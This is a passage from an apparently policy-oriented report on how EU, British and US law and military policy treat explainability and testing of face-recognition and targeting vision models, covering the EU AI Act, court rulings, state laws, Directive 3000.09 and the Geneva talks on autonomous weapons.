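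Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are the fields where a wrong match can do the most harm, but they are exempt from the rule requiring a second reviewer where that rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Searching recorded images

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the shop thief case. Police making a targeted search for a suspect must ask a judge or an administrative authority for permission, either in advance or within 48 hours. But they don't need permission to identify a possible suspect for the first time, provided they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A recording of the theft is presumably such a fact, so the officer could run the search without permission.

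The search would still have to be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and police could not make any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output". This second EU limit resembles the American rule that a match is only a lead, and neither specifies what other evidence the police need.

Another paragraph of Article 26 may do more good. It requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The police control the probe image in a face search, so this rule could reasonably bar them from uploading pictures much worse than those the vendor's system was built to handle. British inspectors found officers uploading similarly poor pictures.

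Police must record every search in the case file. The data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, can ask to see the record, except for sensitive operational details. Both also get annual reports. The article doesn't entitle the suspect to a copy of the record. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, subject to other laws. That may be too short, because some wrongful arrests have taken years to come to light.

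### A right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain clearly how the system contributed to the decision and what the decision's main elements were.

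The article requires an explanation of the decision, so the police could probably satisfy it by telling the matched man that the software put his custody photograph first, that two officers agreed, and that his phone was near the shop. This would not explain why the network gave his photograph the highest score. He would at least learn that there had been a face search, which American police have sometimes hidden. An innocent person who was only on the candidate list would get no explanation, because the police made no decision about them.

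National or EU law can also create exceptions, and a government could well use them to protect investigations.

### What applies now

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties, as the table shows. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act.

| Article | What it mainly demands | Start date |
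|---|---|---|
| 5: live police use | Procedure | 2 February 2025 |
| 13: information for deployers | Accuracy figures and limits | 2 December 2027 |
| 14: human oversight | Understanding of limits, and confirmation by two people | 2 December 2027 |
| 26: searches of recorded images | Procedure | 2 December 2027 |
| 86: right to an explanation | Explanation of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

Police may not have to meet the high-risk rules until after the 2027 date. The rules apply to a system already on the market before then only if its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 31 December 2030 as the deadline for AI components of the EU's large shared databases, including those border officers use.

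The exemption applies to a type of product, so if a vendor lawfully sold one copy before the deadline, a police force can buy the same product afterwards under the same exemption. This gives forces a reason to keep old software, since a new version with a significantly changed design would have to meet the full rules immediately. In face recognition, that could mean keeping a less accurate and more biased product.

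The right to an explanation under Article 86 wasn't postponed along with the other duties, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But existing systems are exempt from everything in the Act except Article 5. If a man arrested today asked for an explanation, the police could reply that the Act doesn't yet apply to their software. He would have to go to court to challenge that, and the court might side with him.

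### From a credit score to a face match

EU data protection law already contains a right to an explanation, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set out what it requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and refused to say more, citing trade secrets. But the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

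The court held that she was entitled to know "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The calculation must be explained even if it is complex. The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

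If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the woman may see. An Austrian rule that generally gave trade secrets priority was therefore invalid.

The ruling doesn't apply directly to the shop thief because it interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which FPF notes doesn't cover law enforcement authorities. A separate directive does, but its right of access doesn't mention the logic of automated decisions. The ruling also concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, though the court held in an earlier credit case, *SCHUFA* (2023), that a score can count as such a decision if somebody else draws strongly on it.

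A customer whom a shop bans because of a face match has a better claim, since the regulation does cover shops. If the guard acts on the match without questioning it, the match is arguably the decision. Under the court's reasoning, the shop would have to tell the customer which two photographs the software compared, their score and the threshold. It could also explain what would have changed the result, for example that another frame from the same video would have scored 0.74 instead of 0.81, below a threshold of 0.80.

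The shop could find this out by running the software again, without anyone having to understand the weights. Disclosing the weights would fail the court's test, because a table of millions of numbers is even less intelligible than a credit formula. A heat map might fail too, because the court wants the principles "actually applied", and a map that would look much the same for a network with random weights doesn't show them. In effect, the ruling requires explanations to be faithful, although the court doesn't use that word.

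The court's suggestion about different data makes it unlikely that "principles" means what the network looks for in a face. If a strict judge did read it that way, no vendor could comply, and the ruling would amount to a ban.

The European procedure for secrets would suit criminal cases well. A defendant who wants to see the other people on a candidate list is asking for other people's data. A judge would look at those people's photographs before deciding whether to disclose them, so the defendant wouldn't face the impossible requirement in *Lynch*, the Florida case.

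An older ruling, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), came closer to an interpretability requirement. The case concerned the screening of airline booking data, and the same court rejected self-learning systems, partly because their opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy. But the law in that case required screening criteria to be set in advance, and police face recognition software normally doesn't change between versions. Reading the ruling as a ban on face searches would go too far, though a defence lawyer could reasonably cite it.

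### Britain: a duty to check

British law on police face recognition comes largely from a case that Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought against South Wales Police for scanning his face with live cameras in Cardiff. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled the scanning unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and because the force had not adequately assessed the privacy risks.

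The court also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to give due regard to eliminating discrimination. The force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor wouldn't reveal what faces it had trained the network on, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable but held that it didn't excuse the force, which couldn't delegate its duty to a vendor.

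The force was at fault for not checking whether the software was biased, even though nobody had proved that it was. It could have checked without examining the network's internals, by measuring error rates for each group, as the National Physical Laboratory later did. *Bridges* therefore requires evidence about performance, and a vendor's secrecy doesn't excuse the police from obtaining it, so a force that can't get the evidence from one vendor has a good reason to buy from another.

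However, the duty only obliges the police to consider discrimination properly, not to achieve equal error rates. Police chiefs dropped the higher threshold for the Police National Database in 2024, and whether they acted lawfully would depend on how carefully they weighed the bias. This requirement protects people less than a published maximum would.

Later litigation has focused on police discretion. The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge in 2024. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force in the High Court, arguing that its policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. That argument does not depend on how well anyone understands the network.

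Parliament has never passed a law specifically about police face recognition. Big Brother Watch complains in its *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology has spread through police forces and businesses without one. The government began to address this with *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2025), which ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and covered other biometric tools as well as live cameras.

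The government responded on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee current and future technologies. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Police Reform Bill would contain the rules for England and Wales, and a separate code would cover businesses. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who currently oversees the field, supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

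The framework is only a proposal, so *Bridges* and general laws on equality, human rights and data protection still govern the police. The watchdog would be most useful if it could set a maximum false positive rate for each group and forbid police from changing the threshold without its consent, powers that would have prevented the reversal in 2024.

### American states

The United States has no federal law on police face recognition, but some states have passed laws of their own. Three of these laws set requirements for its use without mentioning interpretability.

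Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law requires vendors that supply public agencies to let others independently test their software for accuracy and for unfair performance differences between groups, though vendors needn't disclose proprietary data. An agency that will use the software for decisions with legal effects must first validate it by testing it in operational conditions. Police can't use a match as the only basis for probable cause, and must tell defendants about the search before trial.

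Virginia's 2022 law sets a minimum accuracy, which the Kentucky model policy left blank. The software must have found at least 98 per cent of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with "minimal" differences between groups. But a high share of true matches doesn't rule out many false ones. At the lowest threshold in the British laboratory's test, Cognitec's software found nearly everyone who was in the gallery, but it also returned a false match in most searches for Black women who weren't. NIST often fixes the false positive rate before it counts true matches, which helps, but the law doesn't specify that rate.

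Virginia also bars police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application. This forces them to find other evidence, but an officer may take it as a reason not to mention the search. The judge then can't ask whether the search tainted the other evidence. It would be better to require officers to disclose the match and forbid the judge to count it toward probable cause.

Maryland's 2024 law comes closer to that. Police can mention a match when they apply for a warrant, but they also need independently obtained evidence. Prosecutors can't use the match to prove guilt at trial, and must tell the defence which system and databases the police searched.

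In the table, the matched person is seldom the one who gets the evidence.

| Jurisdiction | What must be shown | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU, live police use | That the search is necessary, proportionate and for a permitted purpose | A judge or independent authority |
| EU, police searches of recorded images (from December 2027 at the earliest) | A link to a specific offence, and a record of each search | Regulators, and a judge or other authority except when first identifying a suspect |
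| EU, automated decisions by businesses | How the person's data led to the result | The person, with disputed secrets going to a court or regulator |
| England and Wales | That the force properly checked for bias | A court, if somebody sues |
| Washington | Accuracy in operational conditions, and the fact of the search | The agency and independent testers; the defendant |
| Virginia | At least 98 per cent of true matches found in a NIST test | The state's purchasing office |
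| Maryland | Independent evidence besides the match, and details of the search | The judge who issues the warrant; the defence |

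## What must armed forces know about a vision model used in targeting?

The EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Armed forces must instead follow the law of armed conflict and their own governments' policies. Some of those policies call for AI to be "traceable" or "explainable". They mostly require people to know how well a system works and when it is likely to fail, rather than requiring the model itself to be interpretable.

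### Finding targets and flying the last stretch

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Vision models search the video and draw boxes around vehicles, buildings and other objects. The current version, the Maven Smart System, also handles satellite images and shows its detections on a map, where an officer can mark one as a possible target. In February 2024, a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that the software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

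Bloomberg also reported that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures are almost three years old and don't separate missing a tank from mistaking something else for one, which could endanger people near the misidentified object.

A model's own confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In a US Air Force experiment that Defense One described in 2021, the training data showed a single missile from a slanting angle. On images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, the model was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence was around 90 per cent.

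Vision models also guide some weapons in their last stage of flight. In Ukraine, a drone operator can select a vehicle on the video feed, and the model then tracks it and steers the drone even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit the target the operator selected from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The estimate doesn't measure how often operators select the right target.

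A detector's accuracy alone doesn't tell an officer how far to trust a detection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model finds 90 per cent of missile launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for launchers. Around a remote base with 20 launchers and 50 trucks, it flags 18 launchers and, on average, half a truck. In a busy region with 20 launchers and 5,000 trucks, it flags 18 launchers and 50 trucks. The shares of flagged vehicles that really are launchers are

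$$\frac{18}{18.5}\approx 0.97\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{18}{68}\approx 0.26$$

The officer therefore needs to know about the traffic as well as the model.

### What the law asks of a commander

Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, including doing "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts much of this as binding custom.

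These rules concern the target and the effects of the attack, and none of them mentions how a weapon or sensor works inside. Lawyers judge a commander by what was reasonable given the information the commander had at the time. An early example is General Lothar Rendulic, who ordered his troops to lay waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he believed Soviet troops were pursuing him. He was wrong, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because his belief was reasonable in the circumstances.

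An artillery officer needs to know how widely shells scatter and how far fragments fly, but not the chemistry of the explosive. Similarly, a commander using a vision model needs to know how often it flags civilian vehicles as targets in the current terrain and weather, and at the camera's height and angle. Commanders who rely on the model without knowing this have hardly done everything feasible to verify a target, and they may have to look for other evidence even if they do know it.

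Even a perfect detector couldn't settle whether an attack is lawful. It can identify a truck, but the lawfulness of attacking the truck depends on whether it is contributing to military action. In August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, mistook its driver for a bomber, and killed him and nine other civilians. The best possible vision model would only have labelled the vehicle a car. The Air Force's inspector general blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. A detector also can't settle whether an attack is proportionate, because a building may have people inside even if the model detects none in the image.

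The protocol also requires an attacker to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian. An operator can't do that after jamming has cut the link to a drone. The commander must therefore know before launch what the model will do if, for example, a targeted tank drives behind a bus. This means the model must be more predictable than one that only suggests targets to an analyst.

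Commanders are responsible for the attacks they order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A model can't commit a crime, so this doctrine is a poor fit for model failures. War crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness, so ordinary mistakes don't qualify. But using a detector in snow after reading in a test report that it fails in snow would be good evidence of recklessness. Reading such a report doesn't require understanding the model's weights.

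### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot aim it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. For a weapon guided by a vision model, reviewers mainly need test results and a clear statement of where the force will use it and against what targets.

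Opacity makes the review harder to keep up to date. Engineers can usually say which parts of a weapon a new fuse affects, but after retraining a network on pictures of a new tank, they can't be sure that it still recognises buses. They therefore have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones, which will be expensive for a force that updates its models every few weeks.

Software that only finds targets may escape the review, because a state can argue that it isn't a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That seems right for a system like Maven if officers approve its suggestions quickly, since the software then largely determines what gets attacked.

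### "Appropriate" understanding

The main Western policies all require some understanding, but each qualifies it.

| Policy | Key words |
|---|---|
| US Defense Department AI principles (2020), "traceable" | Personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons (2023 version) | Technologies and data sources "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" |
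| NATO principle of explainability and traceability (2021) | Applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent" |
| British Ministry of Defence principles (2022) | Systems and outputs are "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" |

"Traceable" in the American principles refers mainly to records. Methods, data sources and design documents must be open to audit, so a contractor could meet much of the requirement by documenting the training images and test results. NATO's corresponding principle also includes verification and validation.

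The British policy acknowledges most openly that some machine learning systems are hard to explain fully. Instead of a full explanation, it requires that the ministry be able to audit either the systems or their outputs to a level that satisfies the people responsible. An operator may need to know a system's purpose, its limits and when not to use it. Validation and training could meet these requirements even if the detector is opaque.

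Directive 3000.09 comes closest to an interpretability requirement. Its phrase "explainable by relevant personnel" describes technologies and data sources, and the directive calls only for an "appropriate" degree of explainability, depending on what could go wrong. A strict reader could still take the phrase to mean that somebody must be able to explain the network. The directive is more definite about testing, which must show that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

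The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that a person has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

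### What Washington changed in 2025 and 2026

If testing is to substitute for understanding how a model works, someone independent has to do it. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office to 46 people, about half its former size. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which describes a June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects in a fast-track programme for new weapons in February 2026. Not all of these projects use AI, but the same office has to check those that do.

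On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and does not contain the words "explainable" or "traceable". Its definitions are mostly about behaviour. It defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a controllable system as one whose operation and results people can monitor and correct. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" towards a set of objectives. Developers can do this to some extent by retraining a network, even if they don't understand it.

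Robustness is the most demanding of the four. The memorandum defines it as maintaining a level of performance under varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Testers can't sample conditions that nobody has thought of, so knowing which features a detector relies on would help most here. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research into robustness, though it doesn't seem to have been written with interpretability in mind.

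The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep the phrase "explainable by relevant personnel", so that is the phrase to check for in the revised directive.

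According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves it more discretion. It was uncertain whether the Senate rules would become law.

Pentagon officials have acknowledged that AI projects didn't always adhere closely to the department's guidelines. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes the October 2026 GAO report that surveyed these projects, which included ones for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. The audit found the AI oversight office 70 per cent understaffed and nearly half of the responsible AI plan unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI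 While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). Stricter wording in the directive would achieve little without the staff to apply it. Also in October, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are working to short deadlines to set it up.

### Geneva

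Since 2017, government experts have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties. Their eleven guiding principles of 2019 cover human responsibility and weapons reviews but not explainability. Later working drafts would rule out weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and control, and some versions mention predictability, traceability and explainability as ways to preserve human judgement and control. The drafts don't define what would count as an explanation of a neural network's output.

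The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has pressed since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and on those that target people. It would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, place and duration, and require human supervision.

The Red Cross worries that someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when. The proposed ban applies to weapons whose effects are unpredictable, so an army could argue that it permits a well-tested but opaque detector. That argument is harder to make because the effects must also be explained, but this requirement still covers only the weapon's effects. If a drone hits a school bus, investigators should be able to say that the model mistook it for an armoured carrier in poor light. They could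 find this out by rerunning the model on the recorded video, if the force kept it.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the result similarly. Because every decision requires consensus, a single state can keep explainability out of the text. For now, the only international rules are the general ones on distinction, proportionality and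 precautions.

### Wood's case against explainability

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argued in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that the Red Cross and the Pentagon overrate explainability. Wood's argument has three steps:

- Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so the issue doesn't arise.
- Most military systems that do contain AI use fairly simple kinds, which are easy to explain.
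- For the systems that really are opaque, explanations mainly help the people who design and repair them, and matter far less to the people who use them.

Wood thinks that good teamwork between people and machines matters more than explainability. A soldier who has trained with a system for months learns when to distrust it. Explanations could undermine that judgement by leading soldiers to think an explainable system is less likely to make mistakes. Wood doesn't object to research on explainable AI, but thinks people shouldn't expect too much of it.

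The first two steps don't help with vision models, because a deep object detector is hard to explain even when its task is modest. A gun that fires at anything fast and approaching is easy to explain. That leaves only the third step to rely on, which is consistent with most of the heat map experiments described earlier. An operator with a few seconds to approve a strike is even less likely to benefit from a heat map than a clinician reading an X-ray.

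But armies also include people who neither operate nor design the model, such as testers, weapons reviewers and whoever decides whether a detector tested in one country is fit for use in another. Wood's own argument suggests that explanations might help them, since finding out where a system will fail is a kind of troubleshooting. Training with the detector also has limits, because a crew can learn how it behaves on an exercise range and still be surprised when the enemy does something the crew has never seen.

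A 2020 report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research treats predictability and understandability as separate properties. People can predict an opaque system quite well in familiar conditions, while a system they understand completely can still surprise them because the battlefield is unpredictable. An army that insisted only on understanding its models could therefore still be unable to predict what would happen when it used them.

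### What the Pentagon's own research found

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had tested the idea before Wood wrote. Its explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, and one of the two main problems it addressed was how to help an intelligence analyst decide which of a system's detections to pass on. Research teams built new kinds of explanation and tested them on thousands of people.

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021), Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, some of whom had managed the programme, reviewed its results. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need explanations, and the effort of interpreting one could make performance worse. No single kind of explanation suited every user.

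They also report that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. This is more encouraging than Jabbour's study, in which heat maps didn't reliably protect clinicians from a biased model's errors. Both can be right, since DARPA's teams tried many kinds of explanation on many tasks, most of them unlike combat. Still, a general has little reason to conclude from this finding that a particular explanation will help a particular analyst. The general would have to test that with the analyst's unit, on images that include the model's mistakes.

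### Few pictures of the next war

The argument for relying on tests is weakest where the tests have the least data. A police laboratory can photograph volunteers, but an army can't ask its enemy to park a new missile launcher in the snow. It may have a few dozen images, most of them taken in peacetime and from similar angles. If a detector finds all 30 launchers in a test set, and the images are independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as

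$$1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 9.5\%$$

with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty frames from one video are far from independent, so they would justify an even weaker claim.

Long wars produce data: Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022. But this footage shows one country's terrain and one enemy's vehicles. Armies can fill gaps with computer-generated images or images of their own equipment standing in for the enemy's, though a detector may then learn to recognise the stand-ins rather than the enemy's equipment.

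Armed forces may also lack reliable labels for measuring the software's accuracy, because they may be unable to inspect what they hit after a strike. If they record every destroyed vehicle as a launcher because the software called it one, its measured accuracy will look excellent even if the software was often wrong.

An enemy also wants a model's test results to be out of date. Russia covered parked bombers with car tyres in 2023. A year later Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many vision models to recognise the planes. Few test sets would have included a bomber covered in tyres. An engineer who knew that a detector relied on the smooth outline of the wings might have predicted the problem, and could at least have asked for a test with the outline broken up.
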